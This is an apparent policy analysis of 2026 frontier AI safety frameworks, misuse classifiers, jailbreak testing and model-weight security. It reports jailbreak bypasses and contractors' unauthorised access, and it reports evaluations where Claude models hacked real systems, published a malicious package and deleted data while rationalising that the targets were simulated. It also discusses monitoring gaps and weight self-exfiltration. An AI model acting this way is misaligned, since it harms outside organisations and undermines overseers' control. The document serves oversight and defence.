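Google begins with what it calls early warning evaluations. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes how Google tested one model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Google set eight challenges that covered scouting a target, developing tools, using them, and avoiding detection. Separate hacking exercises, ranging from undergraduate to professional difficulty, mainly tested how well the model could work alone. The model could run its own commands and Python code.

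Google compares the results with an alert threshold set slightly below the critical level. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The model that the Future of Life Institute describes crossed the alert threshold for help with hacking but did not reach the critical level.

After an alert, Google estimates how close the model is to the critical level, consulting outside experts "as needed", and writes a response plan. Most plans would put the recommended protections in place. If the model still seems far from the critical level and its risks acceptable, Google may instead update the alert threshold. Updating the threshold is sensible if the old one was badly placed. But it is also the least expensive response, and Google, which would have to pay for stronger protections, decides when it is appropriate.

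If a later model does reach the critical level, Google needs level 2+ security, or a judgement that its existing security is adequate, to continue developing it. To release the model, Google must also test its misuse safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can take into account how few people will have access, or whether a rival's equally capable model is already public with weaker safeguards. An internal body then decides whether to release the model, and Google may revise the safety case if monitoring after release reveals new problems.

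The full assessment is due before a new model's first release outside Google, not before its training. Google says it assesses risks throughout development and applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. But a model could reach that level during a long training run, and the framework, unlike a compute gate, does not require Google to prove beforehand that its security will be ready.

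In September 2026, Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, withholding it from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The restriction limited misuse by the public, but Google had already trained the model and still had to protect its weights.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Among four other large developers, Microsoft came closest to making further training depend on weight security. In the 2025 policies that METR compared, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Its policy includes securing the model as part of that mitigation, so inadequate security could in principle stop training. Microsoft did not specify what level of security would be adequate.

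Meta promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack if it could not mitigate the risk. It would then restrict access to a few experts and protect the model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta would add these protections after stopping, and better security alone would not have let it resume development. Its more recent *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) cites Muse Spark's refusals of dangerous chemistry and biology requests as one reason for releasing it.

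Amazon promised security measures for any model that crossed one of its thresholds. If those measures were inadequate, it would withhold the model from deployment rather than stop training it. xAI's security standard was to prevent theft by a motivated non-state attacker, but xAI did not make further training conditional on meeting it.

### Whether listing a level binds the company to reach it

The GovAI review says that Google "commits to a higher security standard". This overstates the commitment, because Google can accept a model's risk without meeting the standard. The review is more critical of enforcement. It says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders, and that its governance section does not make clear who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. Google tests its security with simulated attacks but does not promise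 to have an outside auditor confirm the results.

*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that about 90 specialists who assess the risks of Google's Gemini models were due to move in September from DeepMind to the division responsible for public policy and government relations. This could make them more independent of the researchers whose models they judge, but they would still be Google employees, and their new division represents the company's interests.

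Google gives several reasons for keeping its discretion. It cannot always predict which protections will suit models more capable than today's, so it may choose the measures when a model reaches a given capability level. Risk assessment is still developing as a science and involves subjective judgement. Strong security also slows research, so Google wants it to be in proportion to the danger.

These are good reasons for flexibility about misuse safeguards, which engineers can adjust in weeks as they learn how people attack a model. They are much less convincing for level 4, because defences against a state take a long time to build. If Google waits until a model can automate its researchers' work before choosing the measures, it will probably have to accept weaker security or stop for a long time, and it has not promised to stop. Google could reduce this problem without giving up its discretion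 by publishing the security level it meets now and a date by which it expects to reach level 4, neither of which is in the framework.

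## Claude Mythos and Fable: holding a model back until misuse safeguards were ready

Engineers can build safeguards against misuse in months, so a developer can finish training a dangerous model and keep it from the public until the safeguards are ready. Anthropic did this in 2026. In April it gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at hacking, and in June it released a model of the same class to everyone as Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's safeguards did well in tests, but Anthropic later disclosed that contractors and outside testers had used its models without similar protections, in one case for eleven months.

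### Four layers of protection

Anthropic set out the basic design in 2024 as four layers, each meant to catch some of the misuse that gets past the others. The outermost layer is access control. Most customers get the standard safeguards, but some, such as safety testers, may need a version that blocks less. In place of the safeguards it loosens for these customers, Anthropic relies on vetting how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their work is.

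Classifiers are the next layer of safeguards. The one that checks answers updates its score with every token the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company writes rules about what to allow and block, develops training data from them, and trains the classifier on that data. When a Fable 5 classifier blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

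Deciding which requests to block is hard because many requests in biology and computer security are dual-use, meaning that they could serve a good or a bad purpose. People who make live vaccines, for instance, have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Anthropic blocks dual-use requests as well as clearly harmful ones, along with some that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The margin frustrates honest users, but it also means that someone who only slightly evades the classifier is unlikely to get a dangerous answer.

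Monitoring after the conversation can be slower and more thorough, because no user is waiting. A model that uses little compute can scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff can also connect requests that look innocent on their own, if the company still has them. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. A security blogger's review of the company's latest Risk Report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had caught several attacks only by looking across many requests. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026.

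The last layer is rapid response. When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic retrains the classifier and tests it against the new technique. If that takes too long, the company can change the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough to find that it can respond before anyone uses them widely.

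For Fable 5, Anthropic also added classifiers against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Fable's answers. A distilled model could have some of Fable's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic also shortens and paraphrases some of the reasoning Fable shows users, which makes it less useful for training. In the company's tests, these changes to the reasoning clearly reduced what a distilled model gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes these defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

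### How Anthropic tested the classifiers

A classifier can fail by missing a dangerous request or by blocking a harmless one. Anthropic's tests for missed requests ranged from simple checks to long attacks by specialists. The specialists were mainly looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic published the results of these tests when it launched Fable 5.

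| Test | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks | Fable 5 attempts the tasks with its classifiers on, and nobody tries to evade them | No progress on the tasks |
| Single harmful requests | An outside partner asks for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques | Fable 5 complied with none |
| Automated attack | An AI system has 400 turns to get help with a short, usually simple hacking task, and can go back or start again when blocked | More resistant than Anthropic's earlier public models |
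| Human attack | Participants in a reward scheme spend over 1,000 hours looking for jailbreaks, and outside specialists try long tasks | No universal jailbreak, but one outside team made progress towards one |

The first two tests are good evidence that the classifiers recognise openly harmful requests, including those that use well-known tricks, but much weaker evidence that they would stop attackers who invent their own. The automated attack was closer to that kind of attacker, although its tasks were mostly too simple to represent real hacking. Anthropic had not seen a successful jailbreak of the released system on more complex and realistic tasks.

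The team that made progress was from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and had only a brief time to try. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the August report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If he is right, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is less reassuring than it sounds, because the result depends heavily on who does the testing.

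Anthropic measured the burden on honest users by how often the classifiers blocked something. At launch, they did so in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. Someone drafting contracts might never notice the classifiers, while a biologist would run into them constantly, because they blocked almost all biology requests when Fable 5 launched.

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut its interventions by about 85 percent in the company's tests. The model could then explain lab results or help a doctor, but it still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists could not use it for their research. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could also see about 60 percent fewer security-related interventions per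 session. One company founder told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A developer that launches with very broad classifiers will therefore face commercial pressure to narrow them.

### From a restricted release to a public one

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected companies and infrastructure providers use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic said it hoped to release similarly capable models to all users once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. It restated this condition in June without requiring a specific test score or outside approval.

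In the month before the public launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against hacking. On 9 June it released one new model in two configurations, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both described in the model's system card. They have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers and is open to everyone. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the hacking safeguards lifted.

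Anthropic managed this in about two months partly by accepting imprecise classifiers. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, and was no longer sure that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had no classifier yet that could reliably separate the two uses. It estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would delay the release by weeks or months, so it blocked nearly the whole subject.

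In practice, the safeguards counted as ready once they blocked enough dangerous requests, even though they also blocked a great many useful ones. This is a reasonable way to release a model early, and most mistakes inconvenience users instead of helping attackers. It works less well for computer security, because ordinary programming and hacking overlap so much that a very broad classifier would interfere with one of the model's main uses.

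Anthropic made the decision itself. Outside testers tried to break the safeguards and reported their findings, but nothing in the company's account suggests they could have stopped the launch.

### The government's intervention three days later

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals from using them. According to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

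Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It repeated the work with other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. On this account, the researchers had got only as far as the safety margin.

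Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

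If Anthropic's tests are right, the government shut down a model for nearly three weeks for giving help that users could already get elsewhere. But the company had a strong incentive to play down the problem, and its launch tests had not prevented a bypass that outsiders reported within days. The two sides had no agreed way to decide whether the failure was serious. The government could force a suspension only after Anthropic had released the model to the public.

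Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks by four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models gave the same help. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.

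### Eleven months without biological classifiers

While preparing Fable 5, Anthropic discovered that its biological classifiers had not run on any traffic from its outside vendors, whose staff talk to its models and rate their answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing Anthropic's August Risk Report, says that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

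A software flag intended for internal use caused the gap, which opened in the same month that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections. The flag switched off both blocking and logging, so the staff responsible for later monitoring received nothing the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic had designed each layer to cover for failures in the others, but this setting disabled at least two of them.

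Access control did not make up for the loss. The vendors vetted their own workers, and many vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers the classifiers were meant to stop. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found a few conversations on dual-use subjects but no clearly concerning misuse.

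This is fairly good evidence that nobody openly asked for help with a weapon. But a skilled attacker would have disguised the request as ordinary research, which is what makes biology hard for classifiers. Anthropic still thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk of an attack, partly because most of the conversations were short and a person would need sustained help to make a weapon. Mowshowitz disagrees with the general argument, because someone who already has most of the necessary knowledge might be stuck on a single step, and one good answer could be enough.

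Anthropic's February Risk Report did not consider the contractor platforms. In August, the company raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

### Unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview's restricted release depended heavily on keeping out unauthorized users. This also failed when some contractors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not get the weights or any customer data.

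This may be the breach that the press reported at the time. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) cites a Bloomberg story that members of a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. They reportedly used the model regularly afterwards, though not for hacking. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*).

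### Tests in which Claude attacked real systems

Like OpenAI, Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability without their usual safeguards. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

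US Rep. Casar's office sent a letter asking whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been no other cases. The company later found a fourth, from January, among records its first search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model had to find information hidden on a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software (Anthropic, 2026). Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records.

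Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

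AISI had a similar experience with Mythos 5 in July, although it had deliberately given the model internet access. It ran one exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets without authorisation. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Anthropic later checked Fable 5's classifiers against its first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. Anthropic had built these safeguards for the public, and the models in the incidents were running without them.

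### Why testing the public product missed these failures

Requests from an ordinary Fable 5 account go through the classifiers to the model, so attacks on the public product tested how hard the classifiers were to defeat. Contractors and evaluators reached Anthropic's models by other routes, with different settings. Thousands more hours of attacks on the public product would not have revealed the contractors' missing classifiers or the evaluators' open internet connection, because both failures happened where no classifier was running.

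Anthropic's other checks were also incomplete. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledged that its evaluations had relied largely on one protection, the configuration of the test environment. It generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Before release, it had never tried a hacking exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and that couldn't be solved by permitted means.

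Anthropic found several of these problems by luck. An outside tip exposed the stolen key, and a rival's disclosure prompted the search for evaluation incidents. In another case, an employee's AI agents were working unmonitored on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic noticed them only because one deleted many other computing jobs, apparently by mistake.

### Whether keeping a model internal can replace safeguards

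In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had a model, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff use Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

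Keeping Model 2 internal prevents misuse by the public more reliably than any classifier could. It does little to prevent misuse by employees, theft of the weights or harm done by the model's own agents. A thief would want Model 2 at least as much as the released models, and it has only ASL-3 security. The evaluation incidents, which involved an internal research model among others, also show that a model can damage outside systems without outside users.

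Internal use also speeds up AI research. In a test on diagnosing past research problems at Anthropic, Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 on 50.3 percent. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. A company that uses its best model only internally may therefore build the next one sooner, while outsiders have less chance to find out what the current one can do.

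Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before wider internal use and first deployed it where controls were better, but the review was much shorter than one for a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among senior staff. Model 2 did not go through the full set of release tests. Anthropic's internal monitoring covers all of some kinds of agent traffic but only 0.2 percent of others, and the company knows of simple ways to disable it.

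In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found such models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

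Withholding a model can give Anthropic time to build safeguards for the public, as it did with Mythos Preview, but the company needs strong security and containment throughout the delay. Competitors' releases also limit that time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* already considers some freely available models as capable as Mythos 5, although Anthropic said in June that no model was better at hacking.

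### What a readiness test would have to cover

A useful test would start with a list of everyone and everything that can reach the model, including contractors, evaluators, business partners, employees and AI agents. A tester would use each one's access to send harmless requests designed to set off the classifiers, then check that the system blocked and logged them and alerted a reviewer. This takes little work compared with searching for jailbreaks, and one such request from a contractor's account would probably have exposed the eleven-month gap in its first week.

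When a developer has good reason to turn safeguards off, the test would have to examine what replaces them. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to isolate their test environments, verify the isolation before every evaluation and monitor the model in real time. Evaluators should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, which some of OpenAI's exercises lacked. Contractors and business partners need real vetting instead, and someone other than the vendor should check that the vetting works.

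The most capable testers available should attack the classifiers, with enough time to finish. The developer and the government would also need to agree beforehand which jailbreaks are serious enough to delay or suspend a release. Otherwise they will repeat the June argument when the model is already in public use.

An outside body would need the power to withhold approval. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's Risk Reports, but had not done so for the August report. Anthropic instead gave Mythos 5 access to internal records and had it review a draft. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic was unusually open in publishing this criticism, but a review by a company's own model does not replace an independent audit.

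One successful test would not be enough, because safeguards keep changing. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August, it gave the public access to abilities it had blocked in June, which was in effect another release. New vendors and software settings can also open new routes of access.

Under a compute gate, an auditor could do much of this work on the current model before the next training run begins, because a careless vendor or a misplaced flag would affect the next model in the same way. The attacks on the classifiers could not start until the new model was capable enough to test, and the developer would need to finish them before giving its own staff general access.

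## What the 2026 security reviews and break-ins showed about OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were still vulnerable to sophisticated hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, according to the Reuters summary in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Reuters could not verify the story. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. If the ratings are right, the companies can keep out most criminals, but probably not an intelligence agency that targets them.

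Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how both companies protect themselves, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what it takes to stop a country like China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the companies say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on security, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

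Given these ratings, if a compute gate required SL4, the government would have to stop both companies from starting larger training runs today. If it required SL3, the government's decision would depend on whether the companies had reached that level or were just short of it.

### What reviewers can judge from outside

Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been described. According to Faisal, the company said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is serious, but it affects some conclusions much more than others.

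To reach a given security level, a company needs every important protection at that level, so a reviewer who finds one missing can rule the level out. Reviewers can see some gaps from outside the company. For example, RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet defend an internet-connected model against the most capable states, so a company that sells online access to its best model is very unlikely to be at SL5. Reviewers can also learn from past breaches, published policies and former employees.

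Outside reviewers have a much harder time confirming that a company has reached a security level. Public information won't show them whether it has the independent layers of security that SL3 requires, or how it fared against an elite attack team. They may also rate a company too low because it has never announced some of its best defences, or too high because they don't know that one engineer has a security exception.

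The finding that neither company could reliably keep out a capable state is therefore well supported, at least for Anthropic, which says the same about itself. The finding that they are "at or just below" SL3 is less certain. Anthropic's policy partly supports it, because the ASL-3 standard requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does, but a company can do more than its own standard requires. Outsiders have less evidence about OpenAI, whose framework doesn't specify which attackers its security should stop.

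On the day the story appeared, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems to assess both the models and the safety measures. Letting such evaluators examine Anthropic's weight security would remove what Anthropic sees as the main weakness in RAND's assessment.

### What Anthropic disclosed in August

Anthropic had conceded much of this in its August Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July. According to the security blogger's review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's appendix on weight security again puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who use new chains of zero-days. Such an attacker might use one unknown flaw to take over an employee's laptop and another to get from there to a protected server.

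According to Faisal, Anthropic also said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. If that paraphrase is accurate, the company now wants stronger protection even for the model that led it to activate ASL-3.

Anthropic added that no frontier developer can stop the attackers that Anthropic puts out of scope. This is probably true, since the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, also puts the industry's security at about SL3. But Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems, just as RAND couldn't inspect Anthropic's. The claim also makes Anthropic's weakness look normal, so outsiders should want better evidence than Anthropic's statement.

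The August report gives three reasons why protecting weights is getting harder. Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from different providers, some with weaker security than others, so attackers have more places to try. AI models are also improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. Finally, Anthropic is making it harder to get at its models' abilities in other ways, for instance by checking customers more strictly, and this makes stealing the weights more attractive.

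The blogger's review lists ten controls that Anthropic says protect the weights. Several date from the activation of ASL-3. Others are meant to make a stolen password less useful. Staff with special cloud privileges must prove their identity again every hour, and the system rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. Anthropic redacted the caveats it attached to six of the ten controls, and the public version does not show which six.

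Anthropic has good reason to hide these weaknesses from thieves. But anyone deciding whether the company was ready for a larger training run would need to know whether a caveat concerned a minor exception or a way around the whole control. An outside auditor could read the full report and publish only a conclusion. No public account of the report describes an auditor doing this for weight security.

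A future model might also try to copy its own weights out of the company. Anthropic argues that it would probably detect and contain such an attempt. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the company could reliably stop one. He points out that Anthropic did not notice its models' attacks on real systems until it searched old records. That is a fair criticism of the company's monitoring, although the attacks happened during tests that ran on an outside partner's systems, not on the machines that hold the weights.

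### What the known break-ins reached

*AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, September 2026) described a break-in that was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws. RAND recommends such programmes from SL2 upwards, so the discovery partly counts in OpenAI's favour. But it also shows that people who don't work for a state can find a way in, and that a rival's model can help them. Millions of people can reach ChatGPT, and breaking into it does not by itself give an intruder the weights.

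Three years earlier, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology, according to attacksurfaceai. RAND considers such know-how harder to protect than weights. The Next Web reported that the contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission in 2026 did not reach the weights or Anthropic's core networks.

These cases provide little evidence about whether a state could get the weights, because they involved targets other than the weights and attackers who apparently had far fewer resources than a state. They show that attackers can often get useful access to an AI company through contractors, messages and ordinary accounts. An intelligence agency could use the same routes as the first step of a longer operation.

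AI is also making less skilled attackers more capable. CyberScoop, drawing on Anthropic's misuse reports, describes an automated workflow that searched network equipment software and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In another case, attackers used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

This makes a rating on RAND's scale less durable than it looks. In 2024, RAND thought criminal syndicates would probably lack a ready supply of zero-days. If AI agents now provide that supply, a company at SL3 could fall below that level without weakening any of its defences. A compute gate would therefore need a recent assessment that accounts for attackers' current tools, because one from the previous training run might already be out of date.

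US officials also told *The New York Times* that they suspected hackers tied to China of breaking into several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, The Jerusalem Post reported on 4 December. The hackers reportedly used Artex, an AI tool that can automate attacks and move quickly from one target to the next. Reuters couldn't verify this either, and China has historically denied accusations of cyberespionage. If the report is right, agencies with much more experience of foreign spies than any AI company also failed to keep them out. That would support the experts who told RAND that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, though the breached networks may not have had protections like those planned for SL5.

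### Why the lack of a known theft proves little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and the break-ins disclosed since then have mostly involved credentials and unauthorised use.

A company may not know that its weights have been stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A thief using a real employee's credentials may also look like that employee in the records. If the company finds out, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet, unless a law requires it to report the theft. So how strongly a lack of reported thefts suggests that none occurred depends mainly on what a thief would do with the model.

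Suppose an observer thinks there was a 30 percent chance that someone stole a certain model's weights during the past year. If the only likely thief was a criminal gang planning to sell or publish the weights, the public would hear about perhaps nine such thefts in ten. A year without news should then lower the estimate to about 4 percent. If the likely thief was an intelligence service, and the public would hear about only one such theft in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 28 percent.

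These figures are invented, but they show why the lack of known thefts is fairly good evidence against theft by criminals and very weak evidence against theft by states. SL4 differs from SL3 mostly in protection against states, so a company can't use the lack of known thefts to show that it has reached SL4.

### Taking a model's abilities without its weights

In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI warned that China-based AI companies were distilling leading American models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). Distillation uses only a model's answers, so a company can do it without breaking into a server.

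In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic accuses seven labs based in China, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Zhipu, of distillation campaigns since February. It attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic also says that Moonshot secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model.

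Over one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests per day, which would be unremarkable for a real customer. The questions also came from real people, so they would have looked natural. To detect such a campaign, a developer has to notice what thousands of accounts have in common, such as how they pay or connect.

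Relaying Claude's answers to customers would leave Moonshot with a large collection of real questions and answers, which is good training material, though relaying is not in itself distillation. Anthropic can measure the traffic but can't see inside Moonshot's training runs, so its figures are much stronger evidence of how much Moonshot took than of how much Moonshot's models improved as a result. Anthropic counts distillation as successful only if the rival collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and its model gets measurably better at high-risk tasks.

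Distillation and theft call for different protections:

| | Theft of weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| When it can begin | As soon as there is a useful checkpoint | When outsiders can send the model questions |
| What the rival gets | The complete model | Some of the abilities visible in the answers |
| What else the rival needs | Chips to run the model | A model of its own, and the chips and engineers to train it |
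| Main protections | Weight security | Customer checks, monitoring, classifiers and less revealing answers |

A limit on outgoing data slows the theft of model weights but does nothing against distillation. If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges contained about 4,000 characters, they would total around 92 gigabytes, less than a twentieth of a two-terabyte file of weights. All of that data would have left through the service Anthropic offers its customers.

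Suppose a government requires only weight security before a company trains its next model. The company reaches SL4, trains the model and sells access to it. No one steals the weights, but a rival spends several months collecting the model's answers and uses them to build a model with some of the same abilities and none of the safeguards. The requirement would still have helped, because the rival's copy would come later and probably be worse than a stolen one. Terrorists who can't train models would also have gained nothing until the rival released its model. But the government would have overestimated how long the company's lead could last.

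Safeguards against misuse close part of this gap. If a classifier stops a model from answering dangerous biology questions, a rival can't collect the answers. This works less well for programming, where a developer wants to give customers the same help that a rival wants to copy. Anthropic paraphrases what Claude writes between the steps of a task, which may help here, but as of mid-July it did this only for Fable 5.

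A developer could also keep the model internal. Anthropic says all seven labs targeted its generally available models and not Mythos, which is consistent with restricted access making distillation harder. But an internal model would still need protection from theft.

AI companies also have valuable knowledge outside their models' weights and answers. In the week of the *Financial Times* story, the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. Keeping such discoveries secret depends more on the rules for protecting know-how than on weight security.

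### What the companies and the government could do

Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks the companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These are also the main changes that RAND and the draft SL5 standard call for. They could slow development of new models, which is a large part of why companies have not already made them.

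*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun hiring people from US intelligence to help protect them from foreign spies. OpenAI's hires reportedly include people from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, which tracks state-backed threats to businesses, said that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

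Such people can quickly help in areas where AI companies have little experience, such as recognising a spy who applies for a job or an employee whom a foreign agency is trying to recruit. RAND rated states as far better than other attackers at getting an agent hired, so even a modest improvement would be worth having. But new staff can't do much to shorten the years it takes to prepare suitable buildings and chips. Anthropic says it is investing heavily in stronger security, but outsiders can't tell from that alone when it will reach SL4.

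Rosen also wants the US government to give AI companies classified assessments of the threats they face and help from its security specialists. The assessments could improve one of the hardest decisions under a compute gate, choosing a security level for a model that doesn't exist yet. An intelligence agency may know which foreign groups are already targeting AI companies and how. A company that has to guess might prepare for the wrong attack or spend heavily to prevent an unlikely one.

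Government specialists could also run trial attacks that imitate a foreign state more closely than most private testers could. Agencies could help vet employees, which Thiergart and colleagues doubt companies can do well enough alone.

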